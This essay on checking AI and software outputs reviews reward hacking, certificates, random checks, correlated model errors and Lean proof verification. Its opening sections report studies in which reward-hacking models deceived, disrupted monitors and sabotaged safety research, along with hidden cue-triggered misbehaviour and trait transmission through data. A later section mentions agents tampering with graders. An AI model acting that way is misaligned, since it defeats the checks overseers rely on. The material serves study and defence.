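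Developers rarely set out to train a model on insecure code, but they often accidentally reward models for hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this could have the same effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team first told a model about certain hacks, either in its prompts or by training it on invented documents that described them. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training, where the hacks worked. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. According to Rogero, the rates of deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research all rose drastically.

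*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of the team's remedies. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled chats. But up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, so a developer who only chatted with the model would have thought the problem was solved. *Inoculation prompting* worked better, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The team told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, so that it wouldn't come to associate hacking with being a bad character. Anthropic began using this method to train Claude.

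Work in 2026 found limits to both the effect and the remedies. Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with four openly available models. With prompts that described the hacks but included instructions not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. With only the invented documents, two of the four did.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst run that used only the documents, the model misbehaved 12.8% of the time, averaged over six tests. More than four-fifths of that average came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. In a second run of the same training, it did so 39% of the time. Hacking may not explain all of the 12.8%, because a comparison model given the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In two of the four models, the documents alone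 increased misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began, which the Anthropic team had not seen. Reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour, but the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

The remedies can hide misbehaviour so that it rarely appears unless the prompt contains a particular cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked it ordinary questions such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with this instruction was still 22.3%.

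They also trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. After this, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but with the Python instruction 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about one in 250. A short test would probably miss this even if it included the instruction.

Inoculation prompting also left cues that could trigger the behavior it was meant to suppress. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless examples. When they asked for its name in the format of those answers, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training usually suppressed this. But with the same instruction in testing, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told never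 to adopt unexpected characters. Someone who did not know the training data would be unlikely to guess such cues.

None of this proves that commercial models have similar hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's version, the model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. Changes of both kinds reduced the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. In one test, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut the triggered rate from 21.6% to 11.6%. In another, a change that included adding written reasoning cut it from 18.4% to 3.1%. Still, a reviewer should test a system in the setting where it will work, with the same tools and formats, because good behaviour in a chat window is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

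Removing suspicious examples from the training data may not prevent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model can make it misaligned too, even after the researchers removed sequences containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A person reading the remaining sequences would have had no reason to reject them.

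### Two failures without machine learning

Conventional software can also pass its tests and fail in use. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

One routine in this software aligned the rocket's motion sensors before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this so that its launch crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 did not. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it into a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large, the conversion failed and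 the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then treated an error report from the guidance unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had considered this kind of failure and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's planned flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. Simulations of the whole flight used software in place of the real units. The board accepted the technical reasons for this, but saw a definite risk in assuming that previous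 use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A ground test that fed the real unit simulated signals from the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, a US financial regulator, traces a failure at the American stock trading firm Knight Capital to a partial software update. Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades to tell Power Peg when to stop, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers.

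On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the switch turned on Power Peg, which had no working check for whether an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to the SEC (2013).

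### Interacting parts and flawed requirements

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are to be expected in systems with two properties. The parts interact in ways that designers and operators can't foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. Small faults then sometimes combine into a large one, and extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding more interactions. Knight's accident fits this description well. The old code had sat on the servers for nine years without causing trouble, and the reused switch worked properly on the seven updated servers. Once the two combined, the system made about 1,500 trades a second, which left staff very little time to find the cause.

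Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen when every component does exactly what its designers specified, and that software accidents usually come from flawed requirements. Making each part more reliable doesn't prevent such accidents. The Ariane 5 failure is a nearly pure example. The guidance unit's supplier followed a specification that required the processor to stop after any error. Stopping is reasonable after a random hardware failure, because the backup is probably healthy, but disastrous when both units share a design error.

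Perrow thought that some systems would always have such accidents, whereas Leveson believes that designers can prevent many of them by working out what the whole system must never do and enforcing those limits. These two cases support Leveson more, though hindsight makes prevention look easier than it was. The SEC noted that Knight lacked a control to compare the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Such a control could have stopped the trading even if nobody at the firm had foreseen how the old Power Peg code, the reused switch and the missed server would combine.

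The same approach suits Bun's million new lines. Other people's programs run on Bun, and some may rely on behaviour that its tests don't cover. Running a large sample of those programs on the old and new versions and comparing the results would test that behaviour without anyone having to read the code.

### Signs and tests

| Pattern | Sign that reveals it | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
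| Shortcut | Accuracy is much higher on pooled data than within any one site | Try a new site, or alter an irrelevant feature, such as the hospital's marker on a scan, and see whether the answer changes |
| Right skill, wrong aim | The work is competent but the result is useless, or the conclusion is the same whatever the data | Separate things that always went together in training: move the coin, or shuffle which patients received the drug |
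| Misbehaviour behind a cue | The system behaves well in chats but badly as an agent or in an unusual format | Ask the same questions with different wording, formats and tools |
| Reused part outside its old range | The case for the part rests on its past record, and nobody has stated its limits | Feed the real part rare and extreme inputs from the new conditions |
| Old part reactivated by a change | Warnings name a part that nobody thinks is in use, or output is far out of proportion to input | Change a neighbouring component, including on only some of the machines, and run the whole system again |

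## Choosing a check that does not require understanding the work

Each test in that table looks for a particular kind of fault. A reviewer can also check the output itself, without knowing how the system found it or what might have gone wrong. These steps begin with the checks that give the strongest evidence for the least work:

1. Write down what would make the output correct.
2. Ask whether the system can supply a *certificate*, which is extra material that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than finding it took.
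3. Look for a cheap random test that a wrong answer would often fail.
4. List properties that every right answer must have, and test those.
5. Get another person or system to redo the work independently.

Writing down what "correct" means often shows that an output contains several claims. The hospital agent's report contains at least two: that patients on the new drug came back 12% less often in these records, and that the drug caused the difference. Anyone can confirm the first by counting, but the second depends on what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. A reviewer who hasn't separated these claims may confirm the count and accept the causal claim without checking it.

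It helps to choose the check before hearing the system's arguments. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that an AI model claims has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement (for example, overlapping sessions can't share a speaker), so the model's answers can't change what the organiser checks.

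### Certificates

The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, and it doesn't matter who found them or how.

In July 2026, a certificate settled most of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is never zero, the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo it.

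On 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced a map that breaks this rule, and credited Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map turns *x*, *y* and *z* into three outputs:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the third output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the first two are again −1/4 and 0. So two different points give the same outputs. A reviewer also has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a longer but routine calculation.

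The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the map extremely quick to verify but thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Its Jacobian determinant could have had 1,329 nonconstant terms, but they all cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Mathematicians could accept the result before they understood the map, which they explained in geometric terms only later.

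Certificates often exist for only one of the possible answers. One counterexample refutes the conjecture in three dimensions, but no number of maps that satisfy it could have proved it. The two-dimensional case is still open. A 400-kilometre delivery route proves that a route of that length exists, but not that it is the shortest. A claim about every case usually needs a proof, which a computer may be able to check.

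Reviewers can often ask for a certificate. For example, if a system reports a bug in Bun, they can ask for an input that makes Bun crash rather than for a description of the problem.

### Cheap random checks

Suppose a system multiplies two grids of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and gives *C* as the product. Each of the million entries in *C* is a sum of 1,000 products, so recomputing *C* in the usual way takes about a billion multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm checks *C* with about three million. The reviewer tosses a coin to make a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, and multiplies *A* by the result. The reviewer also multiplies *C* by *r*. Each of these three products takes a million multiplications. If *C* is correct, the two final lists always match.

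If *C* is wrong, the lists differ at least half the time. Let *D* be the true product minus *C*, and let *d* be a nonzero entry of *D*, in column *j*. Multiplying the row containing *d* by *r* gives *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that don't depend on *r*ⱼ. Changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this total by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero and hide the error. After 20 checks with fresh coin tosses, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 checks take about 6% of the work of multiplying the grids again.

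Recomputing a random sample of entries would be much less effective. Three million multiplications are enough to recompute 3,000 of the million entries, so if only one entry is wrong, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. Freivalds' test has a 50% chance of detecting the error with the same number of multiplications, because every entry of *C* affects the result.

A similar check works for the Jacobian determinant of Alpöge's map, which is a polynomial of degree at most 18. Suppose the reviewer picks *x*, *y* and *z* at random from the whole numbers up to a million. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if the determinant is not −2 everywhere, the chance that it equals −2 at that point is at most 18 in a million.

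These guarantees come from the reviewer's random choices, so they hold even if the system is trying to deceive. But the system must commit to its answer before it has access to those choices, because it could use *r* to construct a wrong product that passes. Computers also round decimals, so the reviewer may have to allow small mismatches, which lets small errors through.

According to Zhang and colleagues, passing a check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. Asking a model to explain itself doesn't meet this standard, though the explanation may help people decide where to look. Checking randomly chosen requirements of the conference schedule meets it, but the evidence can be weak. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, an organiser who checks 20 of them at random has only a 10% chance of finding the violation.

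People also make mistakes when checking. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a person can either multiply two matrices directly or spend the same effort on five of Freivalds' checks. Direct multiplication is exact in principle, but the person's slips could let a wrong product through up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the five checks. The five checks are slightly more likely to reject a correct product. The researchers assumed the error rates behind these figures, so the example shows only that several easy checks can be safer than one hard one.

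### Testing properties when the answer is unknown

A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer may still know some rules that it must obey. In *property-based testing*, a program checks such a rule on thousands of random inputs. For instance, a sorting program must return the same items it was given, in sorted order. *Metamorphic testing* compares the outputs for related inputs. Adding a filter to a search, for example, should never return more results, and a reviewer can check this without knowing the correct number.

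For Bun, a tester could take thousands of existing JavaScript programs and make changes that should almost never affect what they print, such as adding a comment, consistently renaming a variable, or having Bun pack a program's files into one smaller file before running it. Comparing the new version of Bun with the old one would miss any fault that Claude faithfully copied from the old code. These tests could catch such a fault because they don't rely on the old version being correct.

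The hospital can do the same with its agent's analysis. Reordering the patients should not change the result. Entering every patient twice should leave the estimated effect the same but make it look more certain than it is. Swapping the labels for the new drug and the old treatment should turn "12% less often" into about "14% more often", since 1/0.88 is about 1.14.

An analysis that always reported no difference would pass all three tests, so the hospital should also try invented records in which it has planted a reduction of known size.

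Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much a check for contradictions misses. They gave 15 openly available models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself and must be wrong about one of them, but a model that accepts only the false claim is wrong without contradicting itself. When two models accepted the same false claim in their written answers, both also contradicted themselves in 30% to 78% of cases, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, and the check could not detect the rest.

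### Redoing the work independently

If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. This is the idea behind *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version passed 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

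In Knight and Leveson's experiment with N-version programming, two or more versions of the same program failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one of them tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. The experiment used a single small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so the size of the effect may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless.

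*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points are almost in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

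Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

### Correlated errors among AI models

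Two checks have *correlated errors* if they tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose they let through fractions *p* and *q* of all wrong outputs, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. As Gorbett and colleagues set out, the fraction that gets past both is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If two checks each miss 10% of wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs that get past both is 1% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 3.7% when it is 0.3, and 10% when it is 1.

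Several studies have found that language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

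Unanimous agreement among models can be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so not every disagreement with the human majority is a clear error. But in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

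Choosing models from different companies doesn't help much; the second model's accuracy matters more. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activations. Mixing model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

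A reviewer who has work redone should withhold the original answer and, if possible, ask for a different method or different data. The hospital could ask a statistician to analyse another hospital group's records. If two precise answers to the same question disagree, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may still contain the same mistake.

### When the reference answer is wrong

If many good models disagree with a reference answer, the reference needs checking. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to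 be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

Reference answers can be wrong in other fields too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates, and its audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those answers hardly changed the errors that the models shared, so wrong reference answers were not the main cause of those errors.

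Before rejecting an output because it differs from a reference, a reviewer should have someone work out the answer again. Rechecking some of the answers that match is also useful, because rechecking only the mismatches cannot reveal an error that appears in both the reference and the model's output, and the resulting corrections to the reference tend to favour the model.

### Outputs that have no such check

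Reviewers cannot test some outputs for correctness before they have to decide. If a system forecasts a 70% chance that a hospital will run out of beds in January, what happens in January won't show whether 70% was right. Only the system's record over many forecasts can show how far to trust it. Strategy is even harder to check, because the hospital won't see what would have happened under the plans it didn't choose.

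Open-ended research has a similar problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that theoretical physicists have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation before there is an answer that someone can verify. AI agents seem to have more trouble with the parts that are harder to check. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) analysed 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at whole research projects and found that most failures did not come from mistakes in the physics. In many cases the agent missed key papers, gave a poor reason for doing the project or failed to support its argument.

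*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that no efficient method can verify every computation that relies on an outside source, such as human judgement. But efficient checks are possible when the result would still hold if a small fraction of the source's answers were wrong.

Suppose the hospital agent read 50,000 discharge notes to decide which readmissions were planned, and left the planned ones out of its count. The hospital can calculate how many of these decisions would have to change, all in the most damaging direction, before the 12% reduction disappeared. Suppose more than 1% would have to change. If the rest of the calculation is right, misread notes could have created the reduction only if the agent misread more than 1% of them. A doctor who read 300 notes at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake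 if the agent had misread that many. If the doctor finds none, the hospital has good evidence that misread notes did not create the reduction, but it still doesn't know whether the drug caused it.

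## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave to people

A doctor who reads 300 notes chosen at random from 50,000 still has some doubt about the rest. A proof can cover every case, and if it is in a formal language, a computer can check all of it. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a *proof assistant*, and the most popular one is Lean.

### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof starts with a statement, such as 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Lean defines addition by two rules, *a* + 0 = *a* and *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1. By the first rule, the statement holds when *n* is 0. If it holds for some number *k*, the second rule turns 0 + (*k* + 1) into (0 + *k*) + 1, which equals *k* + 1, so it also holds for the next number. It therefore holds for every natural number. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that each step follows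 Lean's rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

People rarely write out every step of a proof in Lean. They give short commands such as "simplify this", and a part of Lean much larger than the kernel expands them into a full proof. Bugs in that part should do no harm, because the kernel checks its output. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote the proof.

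The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a passed check to be reliable. For a Lean proof, this includes the statement and the definitions it uses, Lean's axioms and rules, the kernel, the compiler that builds the kernel, and the computer that runs it. It doesn't include the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so nobody has to read them to know that the result is true.

### Why someone still has to read the statement

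In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a bad statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version states this for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. It compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

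Nobody could prove this version, so its author would probably notice the mistake eventually. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately put one into a Lean statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with a condition that used this kind of subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then met the condition for every even target from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernel checks all correctly accepted the proof because it did prove the altered statement, so adding another checker would not have exposed the mistake.

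Anyone who knows Lean could find Buzzard's zero quickly, but some statements depend on a great many definitions. Buzzard mentions that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom recently proved a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. The essential definitions in that statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, such as leaving a group off the list, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make the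 statement easier to prove.

### The Riemann proof under Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard published his post eight days before Alpöge released the Riemann proof. It lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions to certify Alpöge's proof.

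The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number *s*, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathlib's natural numbers include zero, which is correct here because *n* = 0 gives −2.

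*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes the earlier problem that led to the condition *s* ≠ 1. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, and nobody had deliberately chosen that value. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if it happened to be zero, Mathlib's hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two other mathematicians worked out that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 altogether. This all happened before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Fukui argues that a statement deserves more scrutiny when whoever wrote it also wrote its proof.

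Andrew Sutherland of MIT also linked the result to statements that don't mention the zeta function. One of them, discovered by the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, uses the sum *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to no more than *H*ₙ + e^(*H*ₙ) × log *H*ₙ. For example, the divisors of 6 add up to 12, and the limit is about 12.8. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, nobody would probably have found a formal proof of this link.

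Compiling so much code takes a powerful computer. In September 2026, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. Buzzard ran it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland reports compiling all 175,187 files of that proof without an error. Dozens of other people compiled it too, and their computers produced the same exported proof.

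Code that compiles may still prove something other than the intended theorem. An author could redefine a term or add a convenient axiom somewhere in 17 million lines. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the theorem's statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools found that this statement exactly matched the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

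The last question was whether every step of the proof was valid. Sutherland ran several checkers on the day of the release.

| Checker | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust | Accepted the whole proof after about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean | Accepted every file, though five needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
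| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions supplied with Lean | Gave no verdict, because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof |

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron and several other independent checkers among those that had checked the proof. The checkers worked from an exported file that contained only the proof's data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks without relying on Sutherland or Anthropic.

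### When the checker is wrong

Several checkers can still accept a false proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you keep applying two rules: halve an even number, and triple an odd number and add 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's proof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda.

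De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the proof passed a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have made the kernel accept a proof of any statement. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

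People disagreed about how much independent checkers help. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames designs like Lean's for putting too much into the kernel. Other systems start from a few basic axioms and build complicated definitions outside the kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. But nanoda also accepted a false proof that exploited a later kernel bug, according to Lean's release notes. Independent checkers help, but their errors can coincide, as they did among Knight and Leveson's missile programs.

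Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a reviewer. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text. The company used the bug to make Lean display check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The check marks a reviewer sees on a screen depend on much more software than the kernel.

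Some people worried that AI agents would look for such bugs to avoid finding a proof, which would be a form of specification gaming. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean and follows its bugs closely, wrote in *Riemann con leche* in December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. His observation is useful evidence, but it is one person's experience, and agents have tampered with graders often enough in other settings that reviewers shouldn't assume they won't exploit Lean's bugs.

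Breitner responded with con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a proof about itself. Claude wrote both under his supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof establishes that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as true statements about mathematical sets. No such interpretation exists for a contradiction, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory itself is inconsistent. Con-leche can still check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

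The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A compiler bug could also make a correct program behave incorrectly. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then to prove that the translation, con-ron, uses the same checking algorithm. The Riemann proof could be false only if it exploited a fault in every one of these checkers, including nanoda, or a flaw in set theory. That is extremely unlikely, and much less likely than a referee missing an error in a long paper.

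### When the paper and the code disagree

Few theorems have a formal statement that experts vetted in advance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't contain a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically run his tests on the release, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

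Lean code can prove the right theorem without following the paper's argument. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with both a written argument and Lean code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two don't correspond. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning to get Lean to accept it, so mathematicians who want to use the written argument have to check it separately. If the formal statement is right, though, a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written argument is wrong.

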